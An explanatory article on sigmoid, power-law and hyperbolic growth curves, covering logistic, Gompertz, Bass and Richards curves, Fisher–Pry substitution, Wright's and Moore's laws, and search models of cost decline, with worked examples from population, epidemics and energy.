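# Sigmoid and power-law models of growth in technology and intelligence

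## The curves and what they are plotted against

Researchers fit sigmoid and power-law curves to data on the spread and cost of technologies, how people learn a skill and, more recently, the abilities of AI systems. A sigmoid is S-shaped: it rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off towards a ceiling. A power law has no ceiling. In its common form, it keeps rising by ever smaller percentages. In another form, called hyperbolic growth, it speeds up until the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

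Forecasters often have to predict what comes next for a quantity that has risen steeply for some years. A common method is trend extrapolation, which finds the curve that best fits the past data and extends it into the future. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that apply this method to technology and found that growth curves were still popular. They also note that the forecast depends on picking a suitable curve. This is hard with early data, because an exponential, the lower half of a sigmoid, a power of time and a hyperbola can all look like the same steep rise on a chart.

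### Four curves and one yardstick

The relative growth rate is growth per unit of time divided by the current level. A town of 10,000 people that adds 200 in a year has a relative growth rate of 2% a year, and so does a city of 10 million that adds 200,000. The four curves differ in how this rate changes as the quantity grows.

In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant. The formula is y = a exp(kt), where a is the starting level, k is the rate and t is time. A savings account at fixed interest grows this way if the owner leaves the interest in. The doubling time is 0.693/k, so at 2% a year the balance doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size.

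The logistic curve is the standard symmetric sigmoid, y = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0))), where L is the ceiling and t0 is the midpoint. Its relative growth rate is k(1 - y/L), which falls in a straight line as the level y rises. While y is small compared with L, this rate is close to k and the curve is almost exactly exponential, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). At half the ceiling, the relative rate has dropped to k/2, but growth per unit of time is at its fastest. Fruit flies breeding in a milk bottle follow the curve reasonably well, as Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot noted in *Doomsday* (1960), a paper on world population. Damping is whatever reduces the relative growth rate as the level rises. The straight-line fall is one form of it, and other forms produce other sigmoids.

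Power-law growth in time follows the formula y = a t^n, where t is the time since the growth began. Its relative growth rate is n/t. For example, the distance a dropped stone has fallen grows as t^2, so it quadruples between one second and two seconds, and quadruples again by four seconds. The stone keeps gaining speed, but the percentage growth rate of the distance falls.

In hyperbolic growth, the relative growth rate rises with the level. The formula is y = K / (T - t)^m, where T is the finite date at which y reaches infinity, and the relative growth rate is m/(T - t). In simple models of queues, the average wait at a counter follows the same curve, with the customers' arrival rate in place of time. The wait rises steeply as the arrival rate approaches the maximum rate at which the clerk can serve customers.

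Von Foerster and colleagues derived three of these curves from one equation, in which a population's growth rate equals its relative growth rate times its current size. If the relative rate is constant, the population grows exponentially. If crowding lowers the relative rate linearly as the population increases, as it might for flies competing for food, growth is logistic. They supposed that people might do better in larger numbers because they can communicate and cooperate. If the relative rate therefore rises as a power of population, growth is hyperbolic.

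A power of time fits the same scheme. For t^3, the relative rate drops by about 21% each time the level doubles. Like the logistic's, this rate falls as the level rises, but it never reaches zero at any finite level, so the curve has no ceiling.

Doubling times make the differences easier to see. In the table below, each curve starts at a level of 1 and takes one year to double for the first time. The entries show how many years each further doubling takes.

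| Curve | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic, ceiling 20 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 2.40 | never |
| Power of time, t^3 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| Hyperbolic, m = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

In the row for t^3, each doubling multiplies the total elapsed time by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so each one takes about 26% longer than the one before. On the hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half the time left before the formula reaches infinity, exactly two years after the start.

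The curves in the logistic and cubic rows both reach 16 after about 5.8 years. Up to a level of 8, the cubic curve slows down more, even though it has no ceiling. A forecaster who took lengthening doubling times as a sign of an approaching ceiling would have mistaken the cubic curve for the one with a ceiling.

### Three meanings of "power law"

A power law is a relation y = a x^b, in which multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor. Writers on growth use the name for three things, depending on what x is.

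When x is the time since the growth began, the quantity grows as a power of that time. The early AIDS epidemic in the United States is a well-documented example. Colgate, Stanley and colleagues (1989), in *AIDS and a risk-based model*, found that the cumulative number of reported cases between mid-1982 and early 1987 grew as the cube of the time since early 1981. Their formula, 174.6 (t - 1981.2)^3 + 340, matched the counts to within 2%. The doubling time lengthened from less than half a year to more than two years, whereas standard epidemic models had led them to expect exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

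The press took this lengthening as a sign that people had learned about AIDS and changed their behaviour. Colgate and colleagues disagreed, because the long incubation period meant that people who fell ill in the early to mid 1980s had caught the virus before such learning could have had much effect. The virus was not running out of people to infect either, since even the first few thousand cases followed the cubic curve. The relative growth rate had fallen by more than a factor of four while the number of cases was not near any ceiling.

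When x is effort rather than time, the usual example is Wright's law, which relates the cost of making a product to cumulative production. The exponent is negative. If it is -0.32, cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, whether from one thousand units to two thousand or from one million to two million.

To forecast a given year from such a curve, the forecaster also needs to know how fast effort will accumulate, because the same power law can produce different cost trends over time. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the last, and cost reductions become rarer. If cumulative production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals and cost falls exponentially over time.

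Hyperbolic growth is also a power law, with a negative exponent and x as the time left until the date when the curve reaches infinity. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In the best fit, the exponent was −0.99 and population became infinite at 2026.87 (13 November 2026), give or take five and a half years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. Under this formula, the next doubling always takes about half the time left, so in 1960, with about 67 years left, it would have taken about 34 years.

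World population eventually fell below the curve. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says the formula matched the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993. For October 2025, the formula gives roughly 160 billion people, while the actual number was 8.25 billion, according to the United Nations data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

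The slowdown appeared in the relative growth rate before it appeared in the population level. Ortiz-Ospina reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026) that the rate peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and was below 1% by 2020. The formula gives a rate of about 1.6% in 1963 and about 14% in 2020. Population was therefore growing faster than the formula predicted when its growth rate began to fall, and about three decades passed before population was visibly below the curve. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Tiroler Tageszeitung also cites, thinks the mistake was to treat a passing demographic phase as a universal law, and does not fault the mathematics.

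Unlike power-law growth curves, power-law probability distributions describe how many items there are of each size, such as how many cities have a million inhabitants, and they need not involve growth over time. When growth does produce such a distribution, the growth itself may not follow a power law. Blasius (2020), in *Power-law distribution in the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases*, found that case counts across countries followed a truncated power law, and explained it by exponential growth in both the spread of the virus between countries and the number of cases within each.

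### Log plots and log-log plots

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A log plot has this scale on the vertical axis and time on an ordinary scale on the horizontal axis. The slope of the curve is the relative growth rate, so an exponential is a straight line. A logistic curve starts out almost straight, then bends over until it is flat at the ceiling. A power of time bends over from the beginning but never becomes flat. A hyperbola bends upwards until it is vertical.

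A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes. Taking logarithms of y = a t^n gives log y = log a + n log t, so a power of time becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent n. An exponential bends upwards on the same plot. Hyperbolic growth is straight only if the horizontal axis shows the time left until the date when the curve goes to infinity, and the line bends if that date is wrong. Von Foerster and colleagues plotted world population against this remaining time.

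An ordinary power of time has a similar weakness at the start, because a log-log plot requires a starting date. Changing that date changes the shape of the line, whereas on a log plot it only shifts an exponential sideways without changing its slope. The cubic curve of the AIDS counts, for example, still bends when plotted against calendar years on a logarithmic axis, because 1982 and 1987 differ by only a quarter of one per cent and the axis is practically linear. The curve becomes almost straight when time is measured from early 1981.

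In *Patterns of the COVID-19 pandemic spread around the world*, Komarova, Schang and Wodarz (2020) compared exponential and power-law growth in the first months of COVID-19. They began counting on the day a country passed one case per million people, then moved the start one day at a time and refitted the power law. Every shift gave a different exponent. Whichever starting day they used, the exponential fitted better for the United States and the power law fitted better for Italy. For other countries the better fit depended on the starting day, so they sorted those countries by the size of the exponent at which the two fits were equally good. About 70% of the countries were classified as power-law.

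Countries further along in their epidemics were more likely to show power-law growth, so Komarova and colleagues suggested that the infection spreads exponentially at first and more like a power of time later. They could not rule out that social distancing had caused the change. If they are right, neither formula describes the whole rise, and a forecaster who has correctly identified the curve so far may still be wrong to extend it.

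The choice of quantity for the vertical axis also matters. The review *Mathematical epidemiology* describes how the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2015 can be broken down into local outbreaks that started at different times and grew more slowly than an exponential for several generations of infection. The epidemic as a whole appeared at first to spread exponentially. A log plot of the total could therefore have suggested a different growth law from a log plot of a single district.

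### Which curves have an upper half

People who argue about S-curves often ask whether a technology has entered the upper half, which makes sense only if the curve has a ceiling. On a logistic curve with ceiling L, the upper half runs from L/2 to L, and the curve enters it at the midpoint. The logistic curve in the table above reaches its midpoint at a level of 10, a little under four years after the start.

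An exponential or a rising power of time eventually passes every level, so it has no final amount and no halfway point. Growth on a power of time can become very slow in percentage terms without getting any closer to finishing. A hyperbola has a final date but no highest level, so it has a halfway point in time but not in growth.

Some quantities have a known ceiling, such as the share of households that own a refrigerator, which cannot exceed 100%. Sandberg and colleagues point out that knowing the ceiling leaves one fewer parameter to estimate. For most measures of technical performance, nobody knows the ceiling, L, in advance, and it is hard to estimate from data on the early rise. Claiming that such a quantity is in the upper half of its curve therefore amounts to estimating L. For example, a level of 12 is in the upper half if the ceiling is 20 but in the lower half if the ceiling is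 30.

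## How a sigmoid arises and what shapes its upper half

To estimate a ceiling, a forecaster needs some idea of what will slow the growth. The logistic curve assumes that the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the quantity grows. Other assumptions give curves that rise in much the same way but bend earlier or later, or take much longer to level off.

### From the growth equation to the curve

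A logistic grows per unit of time by y' = k(1 - y/L)y, which is its relative growth rate, k(1 - y/L), multiplied by its level, y. The factor 1 - y/L is the remaining distance to the ceiling L, as a fraction of L. With a ceiling of 100 and k = 0.5 a year, growth is 4.5 a year at a level of 10, 12.5 a year at 50, and 4.5 a year again at 90.

The curve follows from the ratio of the full part, y, to the empty part, L - y. The full part grows at a relative rate of k(1 - y/L). The empty part loses what the full part gains, so it shrinks at a relative rate of ky/L. The ratio's relative growth rate is the sum of these two rates, which is always k, so the ratio grows exponentially. It equals exp(k(t - t0)), where t0 is the time at which the two parts are equal. Solving for y gives the standard formula, y = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0))).

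This ratio is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k, which is about 6.3 times the initial doubling time. If a new product's market share at first doubles every two years, it should go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in a little under 13 years.

The share rises fivefold in the first half of that time, from 10% to 50%, but only by a factor of 1.8 in the second, from 50% to 90%. After the midpoint, the level approaches one more doubling but never reaches it. The curve slows symmetrically to how it rose. Growth per year is the same five years after the midpoint as five years before it, and the climb from 90% to 99% takes as long as the climb from 1% to 10%. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve can therefore infer the whole upper half from the lower half.

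### Where the damping comes from

Sandberg and colleagues replace the linear factor 1 - y/L in the logistic equation with a general damping function H, giving y' = kH(y)y. H equals 1 when y is zero, falls as y rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. They also require H(y)y to have a single peak. The curve bends at that peak, where growth per unit of time is fastest. They show that every sigmoid, as they define it, has an equation of this form. The shape of the upper half therefore depends on the values of H at levels that growth has not yet reached.

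Imitation produces the straight line only under strict conditions. Every owner of a new gadget must show it to the same number of people each year, pick them at random and persuade the same fraction of those who lack one. Once 60% of people own the gadget, 60% of demonstrations go to people who already have one, so each owner recruits at 40% of the initial rate. But people mostly show things to their friends, many of whom know each other, so everyone in an owner's circle can have the gadget while most of the population has yet to see it. Damping then sets in earlier than the straight line implies, even if everyone eventually buys one. Sandberg and colleagues add that H can take a very different form if the population contains groups that react differently. For example, sales to enthusiasts may give little information about when everyone else will buy.

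When growth uses up a resource, damping may not show until late. Math Insight's *Developing a logistic model to describe bacteria growth* fits an exponential to the first 64 minutes of a *V. natriegens* bacteria population's growth. At 80 minutes the population was below the exponential, probably because the bacteria were starting to exhaust their environment. This one low point suggests damping but gives almost no information about the form of H.

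Oil is a harder case, because the resource is finite but nobody knows how much people will extract. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that annual production follows a bell-shaped curve, so that cumulative extraction follows a sigmoid. He predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues collected the many later predictions of an imminent global peak and found that production had kept increasing. They still consider it reasonable to assume that oil is finite and will eventually cost too much to use. The forecasters could therefore be right that a ceiling existed but badly wrong about when growth would slow.

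A technical design can also have a limit of its own. An electric motor that already turns 95% of its power into motion cannot become 10% more efficient. Here the damping comes from the shrinking room for improvement, regardless of how many people own the motor.

### Gompertz, Bass and Richards curves

Forecasters also use several sigmoids whose damping is not linear in the level, as the logistic's is. The Gompertz curve is y = L exp(-a exp(-bt)), and its relative growth rate is b ln(L/y). This rate is 4.6b at 1% of the ceiling, 2.3b at 10% and 0.7b at 50%. It falls steeply even while the level is low, so the curve lacks the logistic's long, nearly exponential start. The rate also has no finite limit as the level approaches zero, so the curve fits only loosely into a scheme where H begins at 1. Growth per unit of time peaks at 1/e of the ceiling, about 37%, after which the level grows by a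 further factor of 2.7.

The marketing researcher Frank Bass devised the Bass curve to model sales of new products. It separates people who buy on their own initiative from people who imitate earlier buyers. Its equation is y' = (p + qy/L)(L - y), where p is the strength of independent buying and q the strength of imitation. If p is zero, this is the logistic equation. If p is above zero, sales can start without any existing owners, and the curve is a logistic with its lower end cut off. Growth starts to slow at a fraction (1 - p/q)/2 of the ceiling L, which is 45% if p is a tenth of q. If p is at least as large as q, sales never accelerate, so the curve is not S-shaped.

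The Richards curve adds one parameter, c, to the logistic: y' = k(1 - (y/L)^c)y. With c = 1, it is the logistic. With c = 4, the relative growth rate is only 6% below k when y reaches half the ceiling L, but then falls quickly. The inflection point is at (1 + c)^(-1/c) of the ceiling, which is 67% for c = 4. As c shrinks towards zero and k rises to compensate, the curve approaches the Gompertz.

The table below compares four curves that each take ten years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

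| Curve | Level at the bend | Growth left after the bend | From 10% to the bend | From the bend to 90% | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 37% | 2.7-fold | 2.7 years | 7.3 years | 7.6 years |
| Bass, p = q/10 | 45% | 2.2-fold | 4.0 years | 6.0 years | 6.3 years |
| Logistic | 50% | 2.0-fold | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Richards, c = 4 | 67% | 1.5-fold | 7.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.6 years |

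Even a forecaster who has correctly identified the bend would get very different ceilings from these curves. If the level at the bend is 100, the ceiling is about 270 with the Gompertz curve and about 150 with the Richards curve.

Goodness of fit is often not enough to choose between sigmoid curves. According to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Comparison of Six Sigmoid Growth Curve Models*, most of the common three-parameter sigmoids, including the logistic and the Gompertz, fit experimental growth data about equally well. No single curve was the most accurate in all the forecasting studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed. In one, the Gompertz predicted patents on vehicle fuel cells better than the logistic did. Another compared nine methods on patents for two welding technologies. The Richards curve was the most accurate for one, and a general time-series method with no built-in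 ceiling was the most accurate for the other.

### Curves that share a lower half

The logistic's symmetry is an assumption about H, and Sandberg and colleagues drew two sets of curves to show what happens without that assumption. All the curves follow the same logistic up to a level of 0.5, where growth per unit of time is fastest, and then separate.

In one set of curves, H falls at a different slope on each once the level passes 0.5. The slopes are -1 (which continues the logistic), -1.5, -2 and -3. A steeper slope brings H to zero at a lower level, so the ceilings are 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. A forecaster who doubled the level at the midpoint to estimate the ceiling would be right for the first curve but 50% too high for the last.

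In the other set, every curve has a ceiling of 1, but H falls towards zero in proportion to the remaining gap or to its square, cube or tenth power. When H is proportional to the gap itself, the curve is logistic and takes 2.2/k to go from 50% to 90%. With the square this takes 5.1/k, and with the cube 14.5/k. When the logistic curve has passed 99.9%, the tenth-power curve is still below 70% and growing so slowly that an observer could easily mistake its current level for the ceiling.

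These curves are identical up to the midpoint, so even perfect data from the lower half could not distinguish them. Someone who predicts a mirror-image slowdown therefore needs a reason to think the damping is linear, and a good fit to the rise does not provide one.

### Diffusion and the Fisher–Pry model

People use S-curves to describe two different quantities, the diffusion of a technology and its performance. Diffusion is the technology's spread among its users, which forecasters usually measure as a share of households, sales or output. Performance is how well the technology works, for example its speed, efficiency or capability. Usually only diffusion has a known ceiling. Tsai and colleagues excluded diffusion studies from their review because they wanted to know how well forecasters predict performance.

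Fisher and Pry (1971) presented the classic diffusion model in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They assumed that a new technology eventually replaces an older way of meeting the same need completely, and that the relative growth rate of the new technology's share is proportional to the share the old one still holds. These assumptions give the logistic equation with a ceiling of 100%. They reported that the model fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

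They tested whether the ratio from the derivation above, f/(1 - f), forms a straight line on a log plot, as it should if f is the new technology's share. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces their list of 17 substitutions. The list gives the year in which each substitution reached or would reach 50%, and its "takeover time" from 10% to 90%. The table below shows six of them, with the value of k that each takeover time implies.

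| New and old technology | Takeover time | Year of 50% share | k per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and natural rubber | 58 years | 1956 | 0.08 |
| Water-based and oil-based house paint | 43 years | 1967 | 0.10 |
| Open-hearth and Bessemer steel | 42 years | 1907 | 0.10 |
| Plastic and hardwood floors in homes | 25 years | 1966 | 0.18 |
| Organic and inorganic insecticides | 19 years | 1946 | 0.23 |
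| Basic oxygen and open-hearth steel | 10.5 years | 1968 | 0.42 |

Fisher and Pry rescaled time by the takeover time to plot all 17 substitutions on one graph. The points lay close to a single curve. The main outliers came from synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort to promote it disturbed the usual course of substitution.

This is good evidence that many substitutions follow a logistic for much of their course, but weaker evidence about the upper half. According to the fitted curves, at least seven of the 17 substitutions would not reach a 90% share until after 1971, so the end of each of those curves was a forecast. For plastic cars replacing metal ones, even the midpoint, 1981, was ten years in the future. A product that won a few per cent of its market and then retreated would not have produced a rising straight line, so a list of good fits does not show how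 often that happens.

Peterka explained the regularity through investment rather than imitation. He assumed that an established technology has to pay for its own expansion, so one with lower production costs can grow faster. If output from the old technology grows at 2% a year and output from the new one at 12%, the ratio of new to old output grows at 10% a year, and the new technology's share follows a logistic with k = 0.1. The share levels off only because it cannot exceed 100%. Neither technology's output is slowing down, so the S-shape is not evidence that production will reach a ceiling.

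The spread of solar and wind power is a current example. *Electricity in international comparison* (Kleidon, Lesch and Conser, 2025) examines electricity generation from 2000 to 2024 in Germany, Europe, the United States, China, India and the world. It plots the ratio of solar and wind output to the output from all other sources on a logarithmic scale. In every region the ratio rises in a nearly straight line, as expected from logistic growth. Total generation in China grew from just over 1,000 terawatt-hours a year to over 10,000 during this period, which raised the ceiling on the amount of solar and wind power but left the ceiling on their share at 100%.

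Kleidon and colleagues conclude that solar and wind will dominate electricity generation in the long term, because they are now the cheapest sources and their costs fall as production grows. But their plot is based on a ceiling of 100%. If the need for storage and new power lines held the share to 60%, the slope of the line at a share of 10% would be only 7% lower than at the very beginning, which would be hard to see on the chart. At 30% it would be 29% lower. So in countries where the share is still small, a straight line is compatible with a ceiling well below 100%. Germany is a stronger test, because solar and wind overtook fossil fuels there in 2024 and have a larger share than in any other region in the comparison.

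### Foster's S-curve of performance

In 1986 the management consultant Richard Foster argued that technical performance also follows an S-curve when plotted against research effort instead of time. Murray (2008) explains the reasoning in *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture for management students. Early effort brings little improvement, because researchers are still experimenting, failing and learning what matters. Progress speeds up once they settle on an overall design and can work on narrower, better-defined problems. It slows again as the design approaches a physical limit, such as the power of the wind for a sailing ship.

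Murray's main example is phthalic anhydride, a chemical used to make paint thickeners and soft plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at several companies put about 100 person-years into improving its production from naphthalene, and the yield rose steadily. They put in another 70 person-years between 1958 and 1972 but made only limited progress, and improvement eventually stopped. Annual effort had barely changed, from about 5.6 person-years to 5, so a loss of interest does not explain the slowdown.

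This ceiling was unusually easy to find because chemistry sets it. Naphthalene contains more carbon than the product needs, so a pound of it gives about 1.2 pounds of phthalic anhydride, while a pound of orthoxylene gives about 1.4. The limit of 1.2 therefore applied only to making the chemical from naphthalene, and manufacturers could exceed it by switching to orthoxylene. Similarly, the ceiling in Foster's argument applies to a particular design, and a forecaster who applies it to the whole field has to assume that no better design will replace that one.

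Murray tells her students that the S-curve is "not a magic forecasting tool" and recommends using it to ask where a technology stands and which measure of performance to plot. Foster's explanation of the curve supports her caution. In an imitation model, the same contacts between owners and non-owners produce both the acceleration and the slowdown, which gives some reason to expect a symmetrical curve. In Foster's account, the rise depends on how quickly researchers learn and the plateau on the physics of the design, so the curve need not be symmetrical. A field could take off quickly and then spend decades on the last few per cent, or rise slowly and still reach its limit abruptly.

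## How power laws arise and what they predict in place of a plateau

Foster's S-curve plots performance against research effort and levels off at a physical limit. In many records of manufacturing cost, plotted on a similar axis, each doubling of effort cuts the cost by about the same percentage, with no sign of a final level. A forecaster who extends such a power law expects progress to slow and require more effort, but not to stop.

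### Wright's law

Wright's law is named after T. P. Wright, who published a study of aircraft production costs in 1936. The law is c = a X^(-w), where X is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the latest one, a is the cost of the first and w is the exponent. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical exponent, which means that cost falls by about 20% each time the number of units made doubles.

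With w = 0.32, cumulative production has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.32), or about 8.7, to halve the cost. If the 100th unit costs $100, the cost reaches $50 at about the 870th unit, $25 at about the 7,600th and $12.50 at about the 66,000th. The third halving saves a quarter as much per unit as the first but takes about 76 times as many additional units.

McNerney and colleagues fitted power laws to the costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. They warn that researchers have sometimes only assumed a power law. Some researchers prefer an exponential in time, and others a power law in the rate of production instead of cumulative production.

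### Moore's law from the same data

Moore's law was originally that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) restates it as an exponential fall in cost over time, so that it can apply to any technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this general form for 53 technologies, each with its own rate of decline. The general form seems to compete with Wright's law because it does not include production.

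Devendra Sahal noticed that Moore's law and Wright's law can both be true. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that X = X0 exp(rt), Wright's law becomes c = a X0^(-w) exp(-wrt), and cost falls exponentially at the rate wr. If cumulative production doubles every three years, r is 0.231, and with w = 0.32 the cost falls by about 7.1% a year. An analyst with only dates and prices would report Moore's law at 7.1% a year, while one who also had the production figures could report Wright's law with an exponent of 0.32.

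*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) checked this identity on a collection of technologies and found that it held well. Cumulative production grows more smoothly than annual production because a single good or bad year barely changes the total, and the two laws explain past costs about equally well. Hindcasts can compare the laws' predictions, but the clearest test is a period in which production stops growing exponentially.

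### When production stops growing

If the same product's cumulative production has been doubling every three years and its annual output suddenly becomes constant, that output is 23% of the cumulative total at that moment. The next three doublings therefore take 4.3, 8.7 and 17.3 years, and each still cuts the cost by 20%.

The cost falls by 89% in the last 30 years of exponential growth, by 48% in the first 30 years of constant output, and by only 18% in the next 30. The line bends towards the horizontal on a log plot against time, much as it would if the cost were approaching a floor, but stays straight on a log-log plot against cumulative production.

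Shrinking output can produce a real plateau. If annual output falls by about 10% a year, all future production adds up to a little over twice what the industry has already made, and the cost levels off a little under a third below its present level. The market causes this plateau. The technology can still improve, and a new use for the product would raise output and bring costs down again.

This assumes that production drives the improvement. If costs fell because of research elsewhere, they could keep falling by 7% a year after output stopped growing. As long as production grows exponentially, a good fit to Wright's law cannot show whether production or outside research is the cause.

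### Muth's random search

Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) attributes the power law to trial and error. McNerney and colleagues describe the simplest version of his model, in which a factory has one process with a cost between 0 and 1. Now and then someone tries a new method, whose cost is equally likely to be any number in that range. The factory adopts the method if it is cheaper than the current one and otherwise discards it.

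When the current cost is 0.5, half of all new methods are cheaper. Their average cost is 0.25, so a success halves the cost on average. This holds at any current cost, but only one attempt in ten succeeds at a cost of 0.1, and one in a hundred at 0.01. The average wait for a success doubles whenever the cost halves.

The expected fall in cost per attempt is the chance of success, c, times the average saving, c/2, or c²/2. A cost that falls at this rate ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts. The exact expected cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), which is 0.1 after nine attempts, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999.

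Progress at an individual factory would come in steps. The chance that attempt number t beats all earlier ones is 1/t, so the first thousand attempts produce about 7.5 improvements on average, and the next 999,000 produce about seven more. A long stretch without progress is normal in this model and does not mean that the search is over.

A power-law decline in cost can end, though. Muth assumed a fixed population of technological possibilities, one of which must be the cheapest. His theory is consistent with an eventual end to cost reduction, as well as with a slow start and irregular steps. Costs can therefore follow a power law for a long time and then reach a floor. While costs are still far above the floor, past cost data give little information about its level.

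Growth depends as much on the number of attempts as on the odds that each one succeeds. Jones (2022) considers ideas that are combinations of earlier ideas. Ten ideas can form about a thousand subsets, and twenty about a million. Jones shows that if the number of combinations tried grows in this way, the economy grows exponentially, even if outstanding combinations become rare very quickly. Growth therefore need not slow when the returns to each attempt diminish, because the number of attempts may rise fast enough to compensate.

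### Components that depend on one another

In most products, changing one part affects others. In 2000 Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues extended Muth's search to products with several components, and in some of their simulations costs appeared to follow a power law. McNerney and colleagues simplified that model to derive the power law and its exponent mathematically. Their product has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process. One step might be moving a box across a room, first by forklift and later by conveyor belt. Each component affects d costs, its own and those of d - 1 others.

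Each attempt at improvement picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and everything it affects. The model accepts the whole set only if the sum is lower than before. When only one cost is redrawn (d = 1), halving it halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds. When three are redrawn (d = 3), halving their total cuts the chance to an eighth, because all three new costs must be low at once.

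The average cost eventually falls as t^(-1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The table shows the results for γ = 1, which holds if all costs in the range are equally likely.

| Costs affected by each change (d) | Exponent | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
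| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% | 16 times as many |

The row for d = 3 is close to the 20% typical of real products. The total number of components does not affect the exponent, but a product with more components takes longer to settle into the power law, so its cost curve starts with a longer flat stretch on a log-log plot.

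Real components differ in how many others they affect. A component can become cheaper when it is redesigned or when another component that affects it is redesigned, and in the long run its pace depends on the easiest of these routes. The component whose easiest route is the hardest limits how fast the whole product improves. In one simulation of seven components, the slowest could improve only through changes to four costs at once, while the next slowest needed changes to two. The slowest component came to dominate the total cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. In another simulation, four components were equally slow, and the total cost fell much more steadily.

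An observer who saw only one of the long pauses could easily mistake it for a ceiling on performance. As a check, McNerney and colleagues suggest calculating the design complexity from the charts engineers already draw of which components affect which, then comparing it with the exponent in the cost data. The comparison is difficult because nobody can measure γ independently or count attempts directly. Researchers have to use cumulative production, investment or research spending in place of the number of attempts.

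The model also leaves out much of what engineers do. They learn from earlier attempts, and they sometimes change the design so that its parts depend less on each other. In the model, reducing this dependence would speed up progress by raising the exponent. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises earlier models of technological improvement for omitting the exchange between science and technology. This omission matters for long forecasts because a scientific discovery could add possibilities that the original search did not include.

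### Power laws that level off

A power law can also have a ceiling. The usual formula is y = A - D/x^B, where A is the ceiling, x is effort, and D and B are positive constants. The gap to the ceiling, A - y, shrinks by the same percentage with every doubling of effort. Psychologists fit such curves to data on practice, and AI researchers fit a version with a floor instead of a ceiling to the errors of models in training.

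With A = 100, D = 90 and B = 0.5, the level is 10 after one unit of effort, 55 after four, 70 after nine, 90 after 81 and 99 after 8,100. Going from 10 to 50 takes 2.2 units, from 50 to 90 about 78, and from 90 to 99 about 8,000. On a logistic curve, the first two of these increases take equally long and the third only slightly longer.

The curve reaches half its ceiling at 3.24 units of effort, but it has no inflection point, because growth per unit of effort is highest at the start and falls from then on. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the ceiling by waiting for the inflection point and doubling the level reached there.

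For costs, the corresponding formula is Wright's law with a floor, c = F + a X^(-w). The floor F might be the price of raw materials that no improvement in assembly can reduce. Suppose the first unit costs $100, of which $10 is the floor, and w is 0.32. The first doubling of production cuts the unit cost by 18%, but the eleventh cuts it by only 10%. Under the pure power law, every doubling would cut it by 20%. A shrinking percentage cut per doubling therefore suggests a floor but doesn't prove one, because in the model of McNerney and colleagues, a design also improves more slowly if its parts become more interdependent.

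### How feedback leads to a finite date

Progress can also generate more effort. A larger population may have more inventors, and a richer economy can pay for more research. If this feedback is strong enough, the percentage growth rate rises with the level, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

The equation is N' = aN^(1+b), where N is the level, N' is its growth per unit of time, and a and b are constants. The relative growth rate is aN^b. If b is positive, N^(-b) shrinks as N grows. Its rate of change is -bN^(-b-1) times N', which simplifies to -ab, a constant. N^(-b) therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a finite time, when N becomes infinite.

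The solution is N = K/(T - t)^(1/b), which becomes infinite at time T. When b = 1, the curve is a hyperbola and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the relative growth rate starts at g, the time until N becomes infinite is 1/(bg). At 2% a year, that is 50 years for b = 1, 100 years for b = 0.5 and 500 years for b = 0.1.

The kind of growth depends on the sign of b. With b = 0, growth is exponential and N never becomes infinite. With a negative b, the relative growth rate falls as the level rises, and N grows as a power of time. For example, b = -1/3 gives the cubic curve of the early AIDS counts. None of these curves has a ceiling, so a forecaster who has ruled out a ceiling still has to estimate b.

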